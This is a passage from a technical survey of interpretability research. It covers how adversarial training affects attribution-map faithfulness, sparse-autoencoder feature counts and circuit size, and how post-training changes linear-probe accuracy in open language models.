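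Localisation improved a lot in some networks. The success rate for ResNet-50, a widely used design, rose from 36 to 54 percent with plain gradients, but only from 66 to 67 percent with GradCAM. Someone who wanted a well-placed map of the ordinary ResNet-50 would therefore have gained more by switching to GradCAM than by retraining the network. Localisation with pixel gradients usually improved, but in AlexNet, an older design, it got worse with integrated gradients and SHAP.

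Deletion and Insertion are meant to measure the same quality, but they gave opposite results for every group of methods. Nourelahi and colleagues suspected that both were tracking confidence, the probability that a network assigns to its answer.

### How confidence distorts the scores

The ordinary ResNet-50 had a mean confidence of 0.89 on these images, and the adversarially trained version had 0.56. Suppose the two networks responded identically to every removal, except that the second network's probabilities were all 0.63 times as large (0.56/0.89). Both scores are averages of probabilities, so both would fall by 37 percent. Deletion would appear to improve, from 0.108 to 0.068, and Insertion would appear to worsen, from 0.727 to 0.457, even though the maps would be exactly as good as before.

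The actual Deletion score was 0.057, a fall of 47 percent, and the actual Insertion score was 0.496, a fall of 32 percent. Lower confidence could therefore account for most of the improvement in Deletion and all of the loss in Insertion. Across networks, the rank correlation between mean confidence and mean Deletion was 0.88 (1 would mean that both put the networks in the same order). Across maps, the correlation between Deletion and Insertion was 0.86, so a map that did well on one usually did badly on the other. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either score to compare networks that differ in confidence.

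Dividing each score by the network's mean confidence gives a rough correction, which they did not attempt. For Insertion in ResNet-50, it changes the picture:

| Method | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Ordinary, divided by confidence | Adversarially trained, divided by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.585 | 0.500 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.630 | 0.530 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
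| SHAP | 0.631 | 0.536 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| GradCAM | 0.800 | 0.466 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| RISE (hides random regions) | 0.819 | 0.469 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

After the correction, the adversarially trained network does better with the three pixel-gradient methods and worse with the other two. This roughly matches the localisation results, although those come from a quite different test. The correction assumes that lower confidence shrinks every probability by the same factor, which may not be true of real networks.

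The two networks trained on mixed images provide a check that doesn't need this assumption. They are also ResNet-50s and resist attacks far better than the ordinary network, but their mean confidence is almost the same (0.90 and 0.91, compared with 0.89). Their Insertion scores with plain gradients were 0.733 and 0.699, compared with 0.585 for the ordinary network. With GradCAM, their scores barely differed from the ordinary network's (0.825 and 0.820, compared with 0.800). On Deletion with plain gradients, one network did slightly better than the ordinary one and the other slightly worse. This is fairly good evidence that training on attacked images improves pixel gradients in particular, though it comes from only two networks and only the Insertion score.

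These scores have problems besides confidence. In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) built maps by hiding random regions and recording how much the probability changed. People could make little sense of most of these maps, but on ResNet-50 the maps beat GradCAM on both Insertion (0.771 against 0.684) and Deletion (0.104 against 0.223). Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the scores are unreliable without human judgement. That doesn't quite follow, since a network may depend on pixels that mean nothing to a person, and a faithful map would then look like nonsense. But the scores are also computed by hiding pixels and measuring the probability, so it is unsurprising that these maps score well, even if the network is mostly reacting to the holes this leaves in the image.

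Training can also target the scores directly. Yoshikawa and Iwata replaced the hard cut-off between kept and blanked pixels with a gradual one, which made both scores differentiable, and added the scores to the training loss. Fine-tuning then improved both scores while accuracy stayed high. Such a gain may be real, because the network has now been trained on partly blanked images, as the validity condition requires. But a comparison with a network that was not trained on such images would not show how much of the gain came from better maps and how much from handling blanked images better.

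### Retraining, and a case with a known answer

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ranked pixels by gradient size and used remove-and-retrain twice, once keeping only the top-ranked pixels and once keeping only the same number of bottom-ranked ones. Their score is the first accuracy minus the second, so it doesn't use probabilities. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients predict the label better than those with the largest.

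Ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet had negative scores whenever the test kept less than 40 percent of the pixels, which means their gradients ranked the pixels worse than a random ranking would. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores, and a larger attack budget during training raised the scores on all four datasets that Shah and colleagues used.

Real photographs don't come with a record of which pixels a network uses, so they also built a dataset in which this is known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern that carries no information. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking the pattern almost never changed a prediction. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted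 both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call the fault feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also highlights places where the useful feature appears in other images. When they kept the digit at the top of every image, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit too.

A simplified version of their problem shows how this can happen. An input consists of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which is also the label, and the other nine are zero. A classifier can get every case right by adding up the first five numbers. Its gradient is 1 for all five, including the four that are zero, even though blanking those four doesn't change the output. Shah and colleagues proved that, for a very wide network with one hidden layer, at least one of the solutions that ordinary training tends towards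 has this flaw.

Now suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 0.35. This can shift the sum by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, which is enough to reverse the answer. A classifier can resist the attack by ignoring any number whose size is 0.35 or less. After an attack, the signal still has a size of at least 0.65, while the other numbers stay within the ignored range. The gradient of this classifier is zero everywhere except at the signal, so its map now matches the effect of blanking. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on this problem with a budget of 0.35, the gradients highlighted only the signal.

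In this example, the gradient correctly described both classifiers. Adversarial training changed how the classifier computes its answer, and gradients happen to predict the effect of removal for the new computation. The better map therefore reflects a real change in the classifier, not an artifact of the metric. Shah and colleagues leave open how far the same mechanism explains their results on photographs.

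### Guaranteed explanations and traffic signs

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explained each prediction with a set of pixels and a proof that, while those pixels stay fixed, changing the others by up to $\epsilon$ cannot alter the predicted class. The set is minimal, so removing any pixel from it breaks the guarantee. The model's confidence has no direct effect on the explanation, because the proof concerns only which class the model ranks first.

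With $\epsilon$ at 5 percent, explanations of correctly classified MNIST digits contained on average 177 of the 784 pixels for an ordinary network and 128 for an adversarially trained one. These averages exclude images for which the guarantee holds with no fixed pixels, which made up 4 percent of the total for the ordinary network and 52 percent for the adversarially trained one. If these images were counted as having explanations of size zero, the averages would be about 170 and 61.

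Smaller explanations are easier to read but no more faithful, since every explanation for both networks has the same guarantee. Robustness makes explanations smaller almost by definition, because a pixel doesn't need to stay fixed if small changes to it can't affect the answer. In the extreme case, the explanation is empty and doesn't show what the network uses to recognise a digit.

The least favourable results come from a study of road signs. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on American and German traffic signs and compared ordinary training, adversarial training and pruning, which removes a network's less important weights. They tested faithfulness with ROAD, which removes the pixels a map ranks highest and fills the gaps with noisy estimates based on the rest of the image, so that no obvious holes remain, then tracks the original network's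 accuracy. A steep fall counts as a sign that the map is faithful.

With a small attack budget of 0.01, adversarial training made the maps of American signs look noisier, and accuracy fell more slowly as pixels were removed than in most of the pruned networks. On German signs, the adversarially trained network had the least faithful maps of all. Raising the budget to 0.1, however, improved faithfulness on American signs, though it also cut accuracy on unaltered images from 97 to 93 percent. Adversarial training also did better in a second network design, ResNet-18, where it produced the steepest fall in accuracy until about half of the pixels were gone, while the ordinary network's accuracy barely changed.

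### Why the results disagree

Suwal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training gives noisy maps on their data because the images are small, but that can't be the whole reason, since Shah and colleagues found clear gains on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. The small budget is a more likely reason, because a larger one helped in both projects, but it isn't a complete explanation either. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 is about 2.5 parts in 255, and Aggarwal and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with an even smaller budget whose gradients already followed the objects.

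The difference in what the tests compare may matter more. ROAD compares how fast different networks lose accuracy as pixels are removed, but a network that tolerates missing pixels will keep its accuracy for longer whatever the order of removal. If adversarial training increases this tolerance, it will make even a perfect map look less faithful. Removing pixels in random order from each network would show how much of the difference between networks comes from tolerance alone. Shah and colleagues already have a control of this kind, because they compare the top and bottom pixels of the same map.

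Their retraining test can also be misleading, because the shape of the kept region may reveal the class even when the pixel values inside it do not. If a gradient traces the outline of a dog, for example, the new network can learn to identify the class from that outline. The two-block dataset is more convincing because it doesn't depend on retraining and the right answer is known.

If the attack budget is large enough, adversarial training probably makes pixel gradients more faithful, as measured by removing features. The evidence doesn't extend to attribution in general, because GradCAM barely improved. GradCAM already located objects better than pixel gradients did in most of the ordinary networks.

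### Word attributions in language models

Deletion tests can be adapted to language models by removing the words that an attribution ranks highest and checking whether the answer changes. The validity condition is a serious obstacle here, because a sentence that loses its key words is often no longer a sentence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods in Autoregressive Language Models*, measured the severity of this problem in two versions of Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. They fine-tuned one version to classify particular datasets, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. The other was the public instruction-tuned version, which had been through general post-training and received the task only as a prompt.

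They counted an altered text as abnormal if the model found it less probable than 99 percent of the original texts. The table shows the share of abnormal texts for film reviews, with the range across three attribution methods (and, in the last row, three editing models):

| What happens to the top-ranked words | Task-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
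| Replaced with a "masked word" placeholder | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Hidden from the model's attention | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Rewritten by another language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

For the instruction-tuned model, then, the answer may change after deletion because the text is broken, which would make the change weak evidence that the missing words were important. The low figures for the task-tuned model are less reassuring than they look. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out that fine-tuning on one task reduces general knowledge of language, so this model may have become worse at detecting odd text.

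Their alternative is to rewrite the important words instead of removing them. The attribution method picks the top 10 percent of tokens, and a separate editing model replaces them with new text meant to push the answer towards the runner-up label. If the answer doesn't change, the share rises in steps of 10 percentage points, up to 50 percent. The fewer tokens the editor has to replace, the more faithful the attribution. With this method, the rankings of attribution methods were much the same across editing models for both versions of Gemma, whereas erasure and placeholders gave inconsistent rankings for the instruction-tuned model.

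On film reviews, one editor had to replace an average of 33.5 percent of tokens to change the task-tuned model's prediction when tokens were chosen by gradient size, and 44.6 percent when they were chosen at random. For the instruction-tuned model, the figures were 41.4 and 44.8 percent. The instruction-tuned model's attributions were less informative, and its predictions were not simply harder to change, since random choice worked about equally well on both models. On a set of news articles, no method of choosing tokens consistently beat random choice for the instruction-tuned model.

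This comparison does not establish that preference training makes attributions less faithful, because the two versions differ in several ways at once, including whether they had been trained on the task. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also did not test the base model or any version from just before RLHF. Isolating the effect of RLHF or DPO would require testing the same model immediately before and after that stage, with the same prompts and editor.

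Such a comparison would again have to account for the model's confidence. Suppose a model prefers "positive" to "negative" by 4 units of log odds, and removing the word "superb" cuts this to 1, so the word's contribution is 3. If preference training doubled every such margin, the contribution would become 6, although the model would give the same answers and rank the words in the same order. The rewriting test avoids this problem because it records only when the answer flips. Chance differences between training runs are harder to rule out. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input, so a researcher would need to repeat the same training several times to separate its effect from chance.

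## Feature counts and circuit size after adversarial training

Attribution maps connect an answer to the input and skip the computation in between. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuits describe that computation, and since 2025 several researchers have used them to ask whether adversarial training makes it simpler. They measure simplicity in three ways:

1. Reconstruction error: how far an SAE's output is from the activations it tries to rebuild, given a fixed dictionary size and a fixed number of active features.
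2. Feature count: how many SAE features are active on a task, or how many account for most of the attribution.
3. Circuit size: how many connections a researcher has to keep for the model to reproduce a behaviour to a stated degree.

Reconstruction error and feature counts describe what a layer contains but not how the model uses it, which circuit size describes. Suppose two models base an answer on the same two features in a layer. One connects each feature to the output through a single connection, and the other splits each over a hundred weak connections. An SAE on that layer would give the same reconstruction error and feature count for both models, but their circuits would have 2 and 200 connections.

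### Why overlapping features are easy to attack

In superposition, the directions of different features overlap. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ (of length 1) and strength $a_i$, a later layer that reads feature $j$ from the activations $h$ gets

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because only a few features are active on an ordinary input, but an attacker can activate many at once. Suppose 75 other features each overlap with the target by 0.2, and the attacker can change the feature values by a vector of length 0.1. Changing only the target raises the reading by 0.1. Changing the target by 0.05 and each of the others by 0.01 is also a change of length 0.1, but it raises the reading by 0.05 + 75 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2.

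Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed this link in a 2022 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They used a toy model, a small network that compresses artificial features through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. The model's vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. The researchers suggested that robust networks might therefore have to represent fewer features, which would make them easier to interpret but somewhat reduce their performance. Adversarial training did reduce superposition in the toy model, but eliminating it required training on attacks with 80 percent of the input's magnitude.

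In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the mechanism in small classifiers. When the narrow layer had one dimension for each class, the classes stopped overlapping and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In image classifiers, the overlaps between class directions also predicted which other classes an attack would disturb. The average correlation was 0.89 when the ten CIFAR-10 classes had to share two dimensions, but 0.16 when they had ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. A network might therefore become robust in some other way and keep its overlapping features.

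### Fewer features in some networks, more in others

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked for the effect in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet at four levels of robustness. Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, so they used SAE reconstruction error as a stand-in. They trained SAEs that could use 8, 16 or 32 features at a time, and at each setting the error was lower for more robust networks. In the network's last stage, a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features as a clean image, as one would expect if attacks exploit interference.

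If adversarial training concentrates the variation in the activations along fewer directions, an SAE will approximate them with less error even if the features overlap as much as before. This is an alternative to reduced overlap, the only change Gorton and Lewis could think of that would lower the error.

Robust training may reduce superposition by making models drop weak features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained a toy model with 20 dimensions on 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak. The adversarially trained version dropped exactly the 70 weak features in all four settings, which varied how often features were active. The ordinary version kept all 100 features in two of these settings. This resembles the proof by Tsipras and colleagues in which adversarial training makes a classifier abandon many weak features for a strong one.

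The exact match is less surprising given that the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones. The published settings imply an attack budget of roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attacker could completely erase or fake any weak feature. Representing these features would therefore have done little to help a model trained against such attacks. Features in real networks may not divide so clearly into strong and weak.

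Adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, counted effective features with the formula

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total SAE activation over many inputs. Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one has 97 percent and the others have 1 percent each, $F$ is about 1.2.

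In small networks that sorted images into two classes, adversarial training as much as doubled the feature count. With ten classes, the count fell by up to 60 percent. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the count in late layers rose as much as fourfold. The late layers showed no such gain in a version a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues infer that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while one with little capacity to spare discards features.

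This could explain why Gorton and Lewis saw only improvement, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and leaves the same network with less spare capacity. But the two measures also differ. The effective count can rise when activation spreads more evenly over the same features, as in the example with four features, so a higher count doesn't always mean the network has learned new ones.

A low SAE reconstruction error is also weak evidence that a model has learned a simpler computation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on ordinary language models with SAEs trained on models with random weights. In many settings, the two had similar scores for reconstruction and for how well another model could describe their features. The features of the random models mostly responded to single tokens,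 but the standard scores did not reflect this difference. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with key parts frozen at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

### A controlled test in GPT-2 Small

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) measures all three kinds of simplicity in the same pair of language models. Both started as GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, and trained on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. The standard model was trained to minimise the ordinary prediction loss, while the robust model's training objective weighted that loss and the loss under attack equally. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the attack moved each token's embedding, its vector at the model's input, by up to 10 percent of the average embedding length.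 After training, an attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36.

The main task was indirect object identification, as in the earlier example where Tom gives the keys to Anna. The standard model got 99.6 percent of 1,000 sentences right and the robust model 99.4 percent, so a smaller circuit in the robust model would not mean it had lost the skill.

Elimadi trained SAEs with 12,288 features on the activations two thirds of the way through each model, with an average of 32 features active per token:

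| Measure | Standard | Robust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 1.1601 | 1.1293 | −2.65% |
| Features active on the task | 1,612 | 1,196 | −26% |
| Features that account for 90% of the attribution | 343 | 276 | −20% |

The fall in reconstruction error is small but consistent across three SAE training runs per model. Attribution did not become more concentrated, since 90 percent of it came from 21 percent of the standard model's active features and 23 percent of the robust model's. The difference is that the robust model had fewer active features overall.

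For the circuits, Elimadi treated the model as a graph of 144 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and 12 feed-forward blocks, joined by 32,491 edges. A gradient-based method ranked the edges by their estimated effect. Elimadi then kept the top $k$ edges and gave every other edge the signal it would carry if the names in the sentence were swapped. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit is

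$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})},$$

where $Y$ is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. (This $F$ is unrelated to the feature count above.) If $Y$ is 4 on the original sentence and −4 when every edge carries the swapped signal, a circuit with a margin of 3.2 has a faithfulness of 7.2/8, or 90 percent. At 70 percent, its margin would be only 1.6. The table shows the smallest tested circuit that reached each level:

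| Faithfulness | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model (edges) | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust model (edges) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

### Why the order reverses

The faithfulness scores behind these numbers show where the two models part:

| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
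| Standard model | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust model | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model recovers more of its margin from its top 512 edges than the robust model does, but its curve then flattens. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 edges adds only 0.04 to its faithfulness. The robust model reaches a faithfulness of 0.97 with 2,000 edges. Where a curve is this flat, a small difference in faithfulness becomes a large difference in circuit size. At 4,000 edges, the two models differ in faithfulness by only 0.02.

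Superposition might explain the standard model's long tail of weak edges. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that when features overlap, so do the connections between them, which creates many connections that are effectively noise. If adversarial training removes some of this noise, the circuit would need fewer weak edges to recover the full margin. This is a conjecture, because Elimadi did not test it and the edges in the experiment join whole components rather than features.

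The choice of threshold decides which model looks simpler. Elimadi argues that a subgraph below 85 percent is too incomplete to count as a circuit, which seems reasonable because little of the margin remains at 70 percent. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by taking the area under the faithfulness curve, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) explains. The standard model scores higher on Elimadi's version of this measure, 0.87 to 0.60, but that version uses a logarithmic scale for the number of edges, which gives small circuits a lot of weight. On a linear scale the robust model would score higher, because it is ahead at every tested size from 1,000 to 16,000 edges.

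The circuit sizes are also imprecise, because Elimadi tested no circuits between 1,000 and 2,000 edges or between 8,000 and 16,000. The eightfold gap at 95 percent could therefore be anywhere from about fourfold to sixteenfold. At 70 percent, the true sizes could be almost equal. The robust model's score also dips to 0.92 at 4,000 edges. If a circuit had to reach 95 percent and stay there as edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the standard model 16,000, which is only a twofold gap. The gap at 90 percent would stay the same.

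### Replications and the Greater-Than task

Elimadi repeated the measurements on five more models, with different attack sizes and different weights on the loss under attack. Feature counts in this table are averages over three SAEs:

| Attack size | Weight on attacked loss | Active features | Edges at 85% | Edges at 90% | Edges at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 0 | 1,601 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
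| 5% | 0.2 | 1,483 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 7.5% | 0.2 | 1,408 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1,371 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1,370 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 7.5% | 0.5 | 1,266 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1,182 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The models in the second and third rows failed a check on whether their robustness was genuine, but their results show the same pattern. In a further pair trained on FineWeb, another collection of web text, the standard model needed 4,000 edges at 90 percent faithfulness and 8,000 at 95 percent, while the robust model needed 1,000 and 2,000. The advantage at high faithfulness is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one robust model. However, the comparison uses only two standard models, each trained once, and 200 sentences, with no estimate of how much the results would vary with other sentences.

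A second task, Greater-Than, is harder to interpret. The model has to complete a span of years with an end year later than the start year, and its score is the probability it gives to valid years minus the probability it gives to invalid ones. The robust model used fewer active features (360, compared with 563) and needed fewer edges at 95 percent faithfulness (2,000, compared with 8,000). But it also scored much lower (0.44, compared with 0.67). A model may use fewer features simply because it does the task less well, so Elimadi doesn't count this task as independent support.

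### From cleaner features to easier reverse-engineering

The evidence that models with cleaner features are easier to reverse-engineer is mixed. The comparison between the standard and robust models supports this link at 90 and 95 percent faithfulness but not at 85 percent. Among the six robust models, at 90 percent, the three with the most active features need 2,000 edges and the three with the fewest need 1,000. But this split also follows the weight on the attacked loss, and the two models closest to the dividing line have almost the same number of active features (1,371 and 1,370). At 95 percent, all six need 2,000 edges, although the coarse grid could hide a trend. Adversarial training may therefore simplify both the features and the circuit without one causing the other.

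Circuit size is an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to understand. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes different circuits in the same model that are equally faithful, so a search may miss a smaller one. A faithful circuit can also leave out backup routes. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports small circuits that reproduced a prediction on their own, but removing them from the model left much of the prediction's probability intact because other parts of the model supported the same answer. Elimadi looked for backup components, but only in circuits of 10 to 14 components that fell far short of 85 percent faithfulness. The robust model's 1,000 edges may therefore be enough to produce the answer but not all that the model uses.

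A large circuit also has too many combinations of edges to check thoroughly. Senthil Kumar (2026) notes in *Circuit Condensation* that a circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, which a computer can test one by one, while a circuit of 400 edges has $2^{400}$. Cutting a circuit from 4,000 edges to 1,000 reduces the number of pairs to test from about 8 million to 500,000, but testing every subset remains impossible.

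Training that directly targets small circuits can shrink them much more. Senthil Kumar repeatedly removed a model's weakest edges and trained a small add-on to restore its original outputs. In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, this gave a smaller circuit than the best existing search method found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Some of the circuits were small enough to test every subset, and 11 of the 19 tested this way contained no unnecessary edges. But these circuits belong to the modified models, so explaining the original model requires checking separately that it works the same way.

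## Probe accuracy before and after post-training

Researchers can train the same kind of probe on a base model and on the assistant made from it, then compare how accurately the two probes detect a property such as whether a statement is true. In several open models, the assistant's probe is more accurate, which suggests that post-training makes language models easier to interpret. But a probe uses activations from only certain points in the network, recorded while the network processes one kind of prompt. Post-training could change the activations at those points without changing much else.

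### What a probe score measures

Decodability is how well a probe can recover a property from a model's activations. It depends on the kind of probe, the activations and the training labels. A low score shows only that this probe failed, since one trained on a different layer, a different token or more labels might have worked. The score is therefore a lower bound on how much anyone could recover.

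In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how much such choices change the score. One of their tests uses pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". They report the probe error, 1 − AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random false statement above a random true one.

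They examined seven sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. The best layer to probe was between 64 and 80 percent of the way through the network, and reading the last layer instead raised the error by 0.018 to 0.085. With 100 labels, probes did best reading only the last token. With 10,000, a learned weighting of the last 64 tokens cut the error by a further 0.025 to 0.046. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made almost no difference.

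The best token to probe also depends on the property. Chat models receive prompts in a template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a probe distinguished short-term from long-term choices with about 93 percent accuracy when it read the newline at the end of the template, and 99.2 percent when it read the last token of the choice itself. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite tendency for a model's preferences between tasks. In Gemma-3, the template tokens between turns gave better results than an average over the words of the task.

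### Controls against misleading scores

High scores can mislead too. The simplest check is to shuffle the training labels. The probe should score at chance, and if it doesn't, something in the procedure is wrong. For example, a researcher who tries 30 layers and keeps the one with the best test score will usually beat chance by luck. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, left out one of their older plots because it used layers chosen this way.

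A stricter check, the control task, gives each word an arbitrary label and trains a second probe to predict it. If the second probe does almost as well as the first, the first may only be recognising words. Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, but their paired statements serve a similar purpose because the two statements in each pair differ only in the answer.

A word-frequency classifier predicts the label from the words in the text, without using the language model. Wu and Wei found that such classifiers reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on 14 public safety datasets, so a probe could do well on many of them just by detecting vocabulary. A copy of the network with random weights is another useful baseline, because even an untrained network's activations depend on the input words.

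Choosing the right chance level for a probe can be hard. Ravulapalli and Chadha's prompts list pairs of an entity and a task, add some distracting text and then ask for one entity's task. There are 25 possible tasks, so random guessing succeeds 4 percent of the time. But if a prompt lists eight pairs, a probe that detects only which tasks appear, and not which entity each belongs to, will succeed 12.5 percent of the time, which makes 12.5 percent the stricter baseline. When they probed code models for the final value of a variable in a Python program, the probes scored 2.8 to 3.7 times the looser kind of baseline but only 0.9 to 1.2 times the stricter kind.

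When a model is compared before and after post-training, both versions process the same texts, so a giveaway word can't by itself explain why one version's probe does better. But it can hide a difference by pushing both scores close to the maximum.

### Truth probes and the ceiling

The developers of OLMo-3, an open model family, released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Wu and Wei trained a new last-token probe on each one, with between 32 and a million labels. The error was lower after post-training for every number of labels:

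| Model | Labels | Error, base model | Error, post-trained models | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.14–0.16 | 24–33% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 1,000,000 | 0.111 | 0.096 | 14% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10–0.11 | 27–33% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1,000,000 | 0.072 | 0.062 | 14% |

Most of the gain came from SFT. With a million labels, the SFT, DPO and final models had errors within 0.002 of each other. With 1,000 labels, DPO reduced the error further in the 7B model, from 0.16 to 0.14, but not in the 32B model.

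The same results look less impressive as AUROC. The 32B model went from 0.928 to 0.938 with a million labels, which means that out of 1,000 pairs of a true and a false statement, the probe now misranks 62 instead of 72. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the same relative reduction in error adds less to the score as the score rises. For example, going from 0.80 to 0.90 and going from 0.98 to 0.99 both halve the error.

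Plotting the error helps only if there is still some error to reduce. On seven of the 14 public datasets, a probe that read every token of a Qwen2.5 model already reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with 32 labels. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested statements with and without negation, and probes decoded their truth almost perfectly in every model, base or post-trained. A test with so little error can't show whether post-training improved the representation. Measuring relative changes near perfect accuracy also requires a large test set, since halving the error on 200 examples could mean classifying only a few more of them correctly. Wu and Wei's test set had 36,000 statements.

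The table also shows that the relative gain shrinks as labels accumulate. To describe this pattern, Wu and Wei fitted the curve

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B^g}{B^g + (D\sqrt{N})^g},$$

where $D$ is the number of labels, $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters, $E(N)$ is the error that remains with plenty of labels, and $B$ and $g$ are fitted constants. The error starts at 0.5, which is chance, and has covered half of the distance to its floor when $D\sqrt{N} = B$. For Qwen2.5, $B$ was 281 in the base models and 16 in Instruct, the post-trained version. A model with 7 billion parameters would therefore reach the halfway point with about 106 labels before post-training and 6 after it. The second number is an extrapolation, because the smallest experiment used 32 labels, but it fits the OLMo-3 pattern. Post-training seems to make truth much easier to find from a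 few examples and somewhat easier to find from a great many.

Probes had lower error on the Instruct model than on the base model at all seven sizes. With 100,000 labels, the Instruct error was 0.60 to 0.87 times the base error. But for two newer post-trained models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, the error was about 0.005 higher than Wu and Wei's fit to Qwen3.5 base models predicts at that size. This is weak evidence that post-training reduced probe accuracy, because the largest model in the fit had 9 billion parameters and there was no 27B base model to compare them with.

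### Recall of facts from the prompt

Ravulapalli and Chadha found a larger jump in OLMo-2-7B, an earlier model in the same family, when they probed for the task the prompt had assigned to an entity. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT and then levelled off. The model's own answers also improved with SFT. It failed to recall the task in 194 of 400 trials before SFT, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 in the final version.

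The two improvements may not be independent. The probe reads the last token of the question, where the model produces its answer. A model that is about to give the right answer probably has that answer in its activations there, so better recall could raise the probe score even if the model stored the pairs no better than before. Probing a token before the question would help separate storage from retrieval.

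Later training doesn't always help recall. Ravulapalli and Chadha also followed OLMo-3-7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on coding problems. With ten pairs in the prompt, recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint showed no trend. The model may have kept the information and become worse at producing it, but the data are too limited to show this. With 300 trials per checkpoint, the fall in recall is only about two standard errors if the trials were independent. With only five checkpoints, a rank correlation is significant at the usual 5 percent level only if the score moves in the same direction at every step.

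In the same paper, however, the accuracy of refitted probes fell significantly, from 0.864 to 0.792, across a series of checkpoints trained on a coding reward. The accuracy of a fixed probe fell even more. So reinforcement learning can make some information harder to decode, even for a probe trained on the new model.

### Directions for evaluation awareness

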